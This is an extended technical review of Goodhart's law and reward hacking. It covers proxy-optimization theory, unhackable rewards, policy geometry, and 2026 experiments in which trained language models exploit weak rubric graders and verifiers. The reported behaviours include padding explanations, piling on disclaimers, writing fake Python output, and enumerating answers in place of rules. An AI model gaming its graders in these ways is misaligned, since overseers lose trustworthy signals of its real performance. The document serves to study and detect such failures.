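This is a straight line. If a strongly negative covariance makes it slope downwards, higher scores mean lower V from the start, and nobody would choose such a proxy. For V to rise and then fall, the relationship has to bend somewhere, as it does near the edge when the possible outcomes fill a disc.

### What exactness removes from the discrepancy

These theorems do not depend on how X is divided between evaluation error, E − C, and criterion gap, C − V. They therefore still apply to the criterion gap when an exact evaluator removes the evaluation error. Maier and colleagues similarly say that the same reasoning holds for a flaw in the stated objective and for an error in estimating it from limited data.

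Suppose a university ranks papers by citations, and a paper's count is its quality plus an amount due to fashion. The database counts every citation correctly, so E = C. If fashion is independent of quality and has the power-law distribution used above, the last column of the earlier table applies. Among papers that score at least 100, 51% are good, about the same as among all papers.

In that example, the criterion includes something irrelevant. When it omits something relevant, V = C + Y, where Y is the value of the omitted quantity, and the discrepancy is −Y. If Y is independent of C, selecting for high C leaves the average of Y unchanged, so V rises on average by one point for every point of C. The only loss from the omission is that selection does not improve Y as well.

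Y and C are unlikely to be independent if they compete for a resource. Suppose the town with the roads and parks always spends its whole budget of 100, and every division is equally likely. The correlation between C = √x and V = √x + √y is then only 0.19.

| Divisions selected | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 13.3 |
| The 10% with the highest C | 11.9 |
| The 1% with the highest C | 10.6 |
| The one with the highest C | 10.0 |

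Maximizing C is worse than dividing the money at random because the discrepancy, −√y, is highest when the parks get nothing. An independent discrepancy could never make maximizing C worse than random division. Heavy tails play no part, because the discrepancy always lies between −10 and 0.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* similarly objected to its assumption of independence. Smiles ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing if lifeless copies of humans far outnumbered humans. One of the authors, replying to the reader who disliked the word "catastrophic", said they had assumed independence to study the regressional mechanism, and that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

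The limited evidence from language models also suggests that dependence between the error and the goal matters more than how heavy the error's tails are. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the error were light-tailed and independent of the goal, optimization would not make quality fall, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains this, though they allow that a stronger search might still find heavy tails.

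Dependence between V and X also means that reducing the error for only some outcomes can make the selected outcomes worse. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V has a standard normal distribution. If X is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2, v(t) rises without limit. If the error is then removed wherever V is above 1 or below −1, a score of 10 requires either a V of 10 or a V near 1 and an error of about 9. The second is far more likely, so nearly all high-scoring outcomes are now ordinary ones with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of v(t) as 0. It works out as 1, because outcomes with V near 1 need the least error to reach a high score. With either limit, v(t) no longer rises indefinitely.

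El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an exactly computed measure with one wrong parameter. In the simulation, a program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what the user has already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for satisfaction, but the measure assumes a much weaker drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measure, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, which is 98% lower than the 56,539 another version reached. This toy model shows that a high correlation does not rule out a large loss, though they do not offer it as compelling evidence about real recommenders.

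Maier and colleagues conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance because nobody can write V down. The second conclusion is better supported, because they reach the first by extrapolating from particular families of distributions to a discrepancy whose shape they say nobody knows.

### Proxies that can never mislead

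One could ask for a proxy that is safe however an optimizer behaves. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study this for policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions. Let C(π) and V(π) be the average totals that a policy π earns under the proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies with

C(π) < C(π′) and V(π) > V(π′),

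and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms the reward counts. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Rough weights can also be safe. Weighting the rooms equally is safe if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

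This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Under the reward for attic and bedroom, cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all the random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not avoid this problem. If the list of policies is finite, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant across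 policies nor equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It takes into account policies that score badly on the proxy but do enormous good, even if training is very unlikely to find them, as when a robot learning to wash dishes would have to solve climate change. A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The robot rewarded only for cleaning the attic might still clean the whole house if it has time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical test. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

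### The geometry of reachable policies

Whether an optimizer makes one of these harmful changes depends on the shape of the set of policies it can reach. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The proxy reward was a known function and the program could calculate any policy's reward, so evaluation error had essentially no effect.

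A policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and the reachable policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that never act at random. The angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, measured within this space, is zero when they rank all policies the same way.

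An optimizer that starts inside the solid first moves straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the optimizer hits a face, it can only keep raising the proxy by moving along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the starting policy be at (0, 0), let C = x and V = x + y, whose gradients are 45 degrees apart, and suppose y cannot fall below −1.

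| Face | Path of the optimizer | V along the path |
|---|---|---|
| 2x + y ≤ 2 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, −1) | 0, 1, 0.5 |
| x + 2y ≤ 1 | (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, −1) | 0, 1, 2 |

The two rows have the same proxy and goal and differ only in the face. The optimizer slides at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, which is 63 degrees on the first face and 27 degrees on the second. Sliding is certain to be safe only when φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, so the critical value of θ is 27 degrees for the first face and 63 degrees for the second. The actual θ is 45 degrees, which is above the first critical value and below the second. Each new face turns the optimizer further from the proxy's direction and so lowers the critical value, which is why the harm tends to come late.

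Karwowski and colleagues generated 30,400 data points from random worlds, true rewards and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. This shows that the fall is common but not universal, even when the proxy contains no errors. It doesn't estimate how often proxies written by people would fail.

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that θ is at most some value. The optimizer should stop before the first step for which

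(C(next) − C(now))/distance < |C| sin θ,

where the distance is that between the two policies and |C| is the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the flat example, |C| is 1 and sin 45° is 0.71. Sliding along the first face gains 0.45 per unit of distance, so the rule stops there. Sliding along the second gains 0.89, so it continues.

In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward within the permitted angle would begin to fall, even though most others would still be rising. It also needs a reliable limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments of the true reward, which seems workable when the proxy misjudges weights. If the proxy omits something nobody has thought of, the experts would have to notice it before their judgments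 could reflect it.

### True Names

Wentworth believes that some mathematical formulations of a concept hold up under any amount of optimization pressure, and in *Why Agent Foundations?* he calls such a formulation a "True Name". If people could find True Names for what they want, exact computation would be enough.

He imagines engineers who want to stop a device's radio emissions from revealing its internal signals. They might require zero correlation between the two. But suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device emits its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can tell whether the signal was 0. The right requirement is zero mutual information,

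Σ p(s, r) log [p(s, r)/(p(s)p(r))] = 0,

where s is the internal signal, r is the radio signal and the sum runs over all pairs. This holds only if the two signals are independent, and then no analysis of the radio signal can reveal anything about the internal one. In the example, the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

People can also find a robust solution before they have the mathematics for it. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key for every message, was intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it. Wentworth gives nails as another example. When the planners switched from counting nails to weighing them, the factory made useless lumps of steel, but he says competitive markets and reputation have since basically solved the problem. This example is weaker support for his view because a market has no fixed formula for a good nail, and buyers can reject a new kind of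 bad nail when they see one.

One critic replied that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample, since two fair coins may match over a few tosses by chance. Wentworth answered that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. Suppose the proxy C is within ε of V for every possible outcome. The outcome with the highest C then has a V no more than ε below that C, and no outcome has a V more than ε above it. Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε.

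The argument is correct, but it requires the gap to be small everywhere, including in outcomes nobody has seen. The critic said that samples cannot establish even an approximate value. Others pointed out that engineers know how their device works and can, for instance, put it behind thicker lead. Another participant noted that the device might still leak information through vibrations that nobody had modeled. A proof covers every way of exploiting the channels it describes, but no others.

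A True Name for one concept can also be an incomplete criterion for the whole task. An unplugged device has zero mutual information with its radio emissions, so it meets a perfect definition of secrecy, but the engineers also want it to work. Wentworth hopes that True Names for concepts such as goals and abstraction will eventually lead to one for human values, or to something that points to them. In the discussion, one defender of the approach conceded that Wentworth had not given an argument that this could succeed, and supported the approach for different reasons.

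### What decides the outcome

Suppose a delivery firm's software ranks routes by driving time, which it computes exactly, but ignores road safety. Whether this does harm depends first on whether speed and safety conflict. Ignoring safety may do no harm if the fastest routes follow motorways, which have fewer accidents per kilometre, but there is a trade-off if they cut through streets full of children. Even then, the software can save time without reducing safety while the routes are still inefficient, for example by reordering badly ordered stops.

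Once the slack is gone, the damage depends on how bad things can get. Speed limiters in the vans limit the danger. Without such a limit, most of the loss may come from a few fatal crashes, which are so rare that a month of ordinary records would probably contain none. The damage also depends on how much the software controls. The firm can check every option by hand if the software can only choose among ten established routes. But if it can also set the drivers' shifts and rest breaks, it has far more ways to save a minute by making the driving less safe, and nobody will have looked at most of them.

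## Experiments that separate grading errors from gaps in the rubric

Measuring evaluation error and the criterion gap separately requires three scores for the same answer: the score that training used (E), the score that the criterion really gives (C), and some measure of what people wanted (V). Two studies from 2026 have all three. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, uses strong AI models to estimate C and V for medical and scientific answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, uses a much narrower task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly.

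### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and a second model graded the answers by marking each criterion as met or not met. They trained on each subject twice and changed only the grader, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as the strong one.

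To get a better estimate of C, a reference panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel played no part in training. On answers from the untrained model, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields. Most of the weak grader's mistakes were false credit, where it marked a criterion as met and the panel did not.

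These figures describe a fixed set of answers. Training changes the answers, and a model can learn to write the kind that its grader overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore tracked what they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 training steps, they took the model's answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the new credits, which are the criteria that the grader marked as met now but not at the previous check. Then they calculated

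exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits).

If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A new credit does not count as wrong if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

| Subject and grader | Exploitation rate during training |
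|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was false. The reward under the weak grader kept rising, but the reward under the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, also peaked and then fell, from 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained under the strong grader reached 0.316 on HealthBench and showed no such decline.

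Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained under the weak grader, started with almost the same exploitation rate, and both rates rose by about 25 percentage points. Larger models did not exploit the grader noticeably more, which is also what Gao and colleagues found with their two model sizes.

The strong grader's rate of 15–21% looks high, given that it gave false credit on only 5% of all medical criteria. This is probably partly because mistakes are overrepresented among new credits. If a grader marks an unmet criterion correctly at one check and wrongly at the next, the mistake counts as a new credit, even if the model has learned nothing. The lack of an upward trend fits this explanation, because a model learning to exploit the grader should have pushed the rate up.

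The graders gave 53,447 false new credits across the four runs. In 36% of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 35% it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This difference tracked the panel's score during training, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and stopped shrinking around when the panel's score stopped rising. It can warn that the grader is being fooled, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out, because the rubric is its standard.

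### The same answers judged without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a criterion gap by comparing the untrained model with the model trained under the strong medical grader on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair of answers once with the rubric and once without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

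Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 of the prompts. On 304 of these, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the opposite happened on only 8. The same three models judged both ways, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the disagreement.

The judges who worked without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column gives the change for the same trained model on HealthBench prompts.

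| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The composition of the rubrics may explain why only completeness clearly improved. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria for things an answer should include, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for things it should avoid, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the "include" type and slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% for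 the "avoid" type. The biggest gain was in safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer and went from 25.6% to 60.4%.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given prompt, versions of the model that met more "include" criteria tended to make more factual claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was about the same, which suggests that the extra errors came from making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether a rubric with more weight on things to avoid would have prevented the decline.

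Criteria that required the judge to check correctness carried 3.6% of the rubrics' weight, so this case is closer to giving accuracy far too little weight than to leaving it out.

### How much of the loss comes from the rubric?

In a separate comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one removed 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. The science run with the strong grader had the smallest loss, but its trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

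The strong grader also made mistakes, which may have pushed the model towards worse answers, so we can't attribute all of the remaining loss to the criterion gap. The comparison with and without the rubric shows clearly that C and V rank the finished answers differently, but it doesn't show how the model would have turned out if the grader had applied the rubric perfectly.

The stand-in for V is also questionable. The "rubric-free" judges had no prompt-specific rubric, but their instructions listed the five dimensions in the table and emphasized factual correctness. In effect, they applied a different criterion, which penalized padding much more than the rubrics did. A reader who wanted a thorough answer might have preferred the trained model's answers more often.

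All the judges were AI models, which may share blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. That comparison covered judgments on individual criteria, not on which of two answers is better overall. They trained only once per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

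The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts with a majority winner. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the milder effects consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. But neither the training nor the rubric-free judges used those rubrics, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop in the rubric-free ratings. The size of the loss evidently depends a good deal on the prompts.

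### A task with a computable true reward

Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program can work out the correct explanation, so they didn't need an AI to judge quality. Companies often use a fixed list of rules to decide whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. In this experiment, the rules depended on ten features of the situation, including the user's role, how the user had logged in and where the data would go. These features had 124,416 possible combinations. A language model received the situation, the rules and the decision, and wrote a few sentences explaining why the rules allowed or blocked the action.

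A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing those features settles the decision, whatever the values of the others. It is minimal if no feature can be left out. For example, if the rules block every intern who sends data to a public website, then "intern" and "public website" together are a minimal sufficient reason for blocking that action. The program finds all such reasons by checking every combination.

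The true reward combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that appear in at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever minimal reason it covers best. The reward is

V = 2PR/(P + R),

minus penalties for stating the wrong decision or writing too much. One explanation from the experiment cited eight features, of which only three were relevant. It had a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so its true reward was 0.55. Citing only the three relevant features would have earned 1.

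Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact reward and then against seven kinds of degraded verifier. They recorded the true reward throughout. All runs started from the same model, which had an average true reward of 0.731 on 96 test cases with rules it had not trained on. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

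| Training verifier | How it differs from the true reward | Fault | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact control | no difference | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | scores only how far the cited features settle the decision | criterion gap | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | ignores precision | criterion gap | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | ignores the reasons and checks the stated decision | criterion gap | 0.714 |
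| Coarse taxonomy | treats related features as the same | mostly criterion gap | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Noise, 5% | misreads each feature with 5% probability | evaluation error | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | the same with 15% probability | evaluation error | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | the same with 30% probability | evaluation error | 0.641 |
| Stale policy | uses a copy of the rules with one rule missing | evaluation error | 0.875, 0.840 |
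| Language-model judge | has a language model read the explanation | evaluation error | 0.865 |

The faults column uses the distinction between grading errors and gaps in the rubric, which Arunkumar and colleagues do not draw in these terms. The sufficiency, recall-only and outcome-only verifiers apply their own standards without error, but those standards are incomplete. The noisy verifier, the stale policy and the language-model judge are meant to apply the full standard but get some facts wrong.

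The coarse taxonomy is harder to classify. It groups together, for instance, three flags that describe the data being sent, so an explanation that cites the wrong one still gets credit. That credit is a mistake if the criterion is to name the right feature, but not if it is to name the right group of features. The grouping is part of the scoring standard as written, and applying it more carefully would not change any score, so the problem fits better as a criterion gap.

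The exact control averaged 0.871, and the language-model judge came within 0.01 of it. Both runs with the sufficiency verifier ended below the starting point. An exact evaluator with an incomplete criterion can therefore do worse than a fallible evaluator with the full one. But the 30% noise did as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, and the coarse taxonomy did little, so the kind of fault in a verifier does not by itself predict the harm.

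### Padding and starvation

An explanation can always satisfy the sufficiency verifier by citing all ten features, since fixing them all determines the decision. The model learned to cite more features, which Arunkumar and colleagues call padding. The number cited rose from about six to 7.5 in one run and from about five to 8.6 in the other. The verifier's average score reached 0.94 on the test cases while the true reward fell. The recall-only verifier also led to padding, because it doesn't penalize irrelevant features either.

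The explanations' word count did not increase, so a length check would have missed the problem. Otherwise the problem resembles the one with the medical rubrics, where the criterion gave plenty of credit for including the right things and deducted little for including the wrong ones.

The outcome-only verifier failed differently, because its criterion was too easy. The training method has the model write eight explanations for each case and learns from the differences between their scores. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so on 137 of the 150 steps all eight got full marks and there was nothing to learn from. The final true reward of 0.714 is within sampling error of the starting value, so the loss is mainly missed improvement rather than harm done by training.

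The 15% noise applies to each of the ten features separately, so the chance that the verifier misreads at least one of them is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. At 5% noise the chance is 40%, and the model still improved substantially.

### Predicting the damage before training

Arunkumar and colleagues wanted to know whether someone could recognize a harmful verifier before training with it. They wrote test explanations whose true rewards they knew, including good ones, padded ones and ones that cited only irrelevant features, and had each verifier score them. From these scores they calculated two quantities:

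- *Selection error* is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error, so a verifier that can't tell them apart scores 0.5.
- *The signed gap* is the average of E − V. A verifier with a positive gap overrates explanations on average and is "optimistic". One with a negative gap underrates them and is "pessimistic".

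The table compares these with the damage, which is the control's average final reward minus the reward under the degraded verifier.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.179 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.158 |
| Coarse taxonomy | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.051 |
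| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.230 |
| Stale policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.006 |

The harmless verifiers all have low selection error. The stale policy underrates explanations by more than the 15% noise does, but it usually ranks them correctly. Ranking matters here because the training method uses only differences within a group, which is also why a constant error in a score does no damage.

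For these runs, the damage approximately follows

damage = β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps on which the scores in a group differed. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a predicted damage of 0.207, compared with 0.204 observed. The formula does worse for the outcome-only verifier, where it gives 0.07 and the true figure is 0.158. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted it after these runs had finished, so the close match is not a successful forecast.

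They explain the larger coefficient by saying that an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the model can easily reach, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour. That is plausible, but all the optimistic verifiers in the table have a criterion gap and all the pessimistic ones have evaluation errors, so either the optimism or the criterion gap could explain the larger coefficient.

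Other experiments show that optimistic errors can ruin training even when the criterion is complete. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a verifier that checked answers against the correct ones but also accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a Python program followed by made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and its accuracy stopped improving too early. The damage depended on what the model tended to write along with the word, so the verifier's initial error rate did not predict it.

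Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a rubric judge in a similar way. Their training score was

E = C + 0.5b,

where C is an ordinary judge's score and b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting at steps ranging from 68 to 478. Training without a bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. In the other two settings the model never found the bonus, probably because it rarely wrote the feature in the first place.

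### What failed to replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their experiment with different software and hardware, using eight further configurations and two base models. The sufficiency verifier did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. But the damage was much smaller than in the original runs, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an original average of 0.218.

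They registered possible explanations in advance and tested them. The number of parameters they trained, the model's numerical precision and the use of a stronger starting model did not explain the difference, so its cause remains unknown. They also planned to test an 8-billion-parameter model, but it ran out of memory. Of the predictions they could score in these replications, nine held, six failed and one held only within the margin of error.

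The recall-only verifier caused the largest drop in the new runs, 0.122. Noise of 15% caused drops of only 0.018 and 0.012, compared with about 0.2 originally. Noise of 30% caused a drop of about 0.07, still fairly close to the 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier under the same conditions. Heavy noise and an incomplete criterion therefore still did roughly similar harm, though much less than in the original runs. The good result for the language-model judge comes from a single run.

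A further test used real access rules from public software projects. The model that had learned to pad cited nearly every feature, with a recall of 0.965 but a precision of only 0.702. It still had the highest average value of 2PR/(P + R) among the models tested, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two trained on the exact reward. These differences are within the margin of error, but the formula serving as the true reward failed to penalize padding clearly on these rules. Nobody asked readers which explanations they found useful, so even here V is a formula that stands in for a good explanation.

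### How much error training can tolerate

Rubric training can work even though almost all of it involves some evaluation errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic verifiers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false credit that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or destroy what it has learned.

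A simple calculation shows why random errors can be tolerable. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability m. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − f − m.

As long as J is positive, training pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. A Qwen model still went from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was 0.4. The calculation gives only the average direction of learning, which a particular model may not follow.

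Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied this in more detail for short programming problems. In their main experiment they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once, with probability p. This exactly reverses the direction in which the model learns from that group, so the average learning signal shrinks by a factor of

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

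At p = 0.3, the signal keeps the right direction and 40% of its strength. The final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result for noise up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the 1- and 2-point differences, though. At 20% noise, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

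Errors that affect individual answers within a group did more harm, probably because they change which answers look best. With 10% noise of this kind, the best scores were 0.854 and 0.864, compared with 0.900 without noise. Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment also had this kind of noise, which may help explain why it was so damaging in their original runs.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the program's tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was only 0.704, and the score then fell while the judge's ratings rose, much as happened with the weak medical grader. The researchers ran each judge only once and don't claim to have found a general level of error that training can tolerate.

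None of this evidence shows that training still works when the grading criteria are incomplete. The experiments with planted noise treat unit tests or an answer key as the standard and measure what happens when the training score departs from it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* similarly rates a training verifier by how often it agrees with a stronger one on the same criteria, and notes that agreement does not establish correctness. Two verifiers that apply the same rubric can agree perfectly and still both miss whatever the rubric omits.

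Random grading errors can at worst erase a useful training signal, unless the verifier is wrong more often than right. A criterion missing from the rubric can make the signal reward worse answers from the start. For example, if long answers meet more criteria, an exact evaluator that ignores conciseness gives concise answers lower scores on average, and training makes the answers longer.

Gupta and Joshi also warn that the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in their review that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use models with more than 32 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues used only Qwen models, and Arunkumar and colleagues used one Qwen model and one other small model.

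### How hard these runs optimized

Neither study tested extreme optimization. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for fewer than 500 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Arunkumar and colleagues trained for 150 steps, many of which produced no update. Both studies still found losses, so an incomplete criterion can do harm under ordinary training. The little evidence on how much worse the harm would get with far more optimization is mixed. When Arunkumar and colleagues doubled the training of their other base model to 300 steps, it cited more features, but its true reward was not lower than the control's by more than the margin of error.

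In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 600 steps on medical and science rubrics, again with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The training grader and a stronger judge then both scored the model's answers on separate benchmarks. On the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over the last 200 steps, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Because both judges applied the same criteria, the growing difference between their scores is evaluation error. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a strong grader, so their results don't show how the loss from an incomplete rubric would grow over a longer run.

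## Exact checkers for code, logic and proofs

Sorting a list is one of the simplest programming tasks, and a computer can check the result without error. Suppose a specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 also meets it, so the checker correctly accepts both.

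The usual fix is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. The checker has to count how often each value occurs. If it checked only that the two lists have the same length and contain the same values, a program given 3, 1, 1 could return 1, 3, 3 and still pass.

For a list of plain numbers, exactly one output now passes for each input, and it is the one people want. The specification still leaves out several things that people may care about:

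- *Running time.* A program could try every arrangement of the items until it finds one in order. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, which would take up to 77 years at a billion per second.
- *Memory.* To sort three ten-digit phone numbers, a program could set up a separate counter for each of the ten billion possible numbers.
- *The order of equal items.* A manager who has sorted the staff by name may then sort them by department and expect the names to stay in order within each department. The specification lets the program shuffle them.

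Each of these needs another sentence in the specification. A better checker would not help, because the checker already applies both rules perfectly.

### Rules that only list the answers

Language models have exploited a gap much like the one in the first sorting specification. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A verifier ran the rule and checked whether it gave every train the right label.

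Some models instead listed the answers one by one, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". Others wrote what looked like a rule but named particular cars, so that a train counted as eastbound if it contained any of them. The verifier accepted both because all the labels were right. The prompt had asked for a general pattern, but the verifier checked only whether the given trains were labeled correctly, so the fault is best classified as a criterion gap.

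To detect these answers, Helff and colleagues devised isomorphic perturbation testing. It works as follows:

1. The model writes one rule.
2. The verifier runs the rule on the original trains.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name but leaves colours, lengths and other attributes alone.
4. The verifier runs the same rule on the renamed trains.

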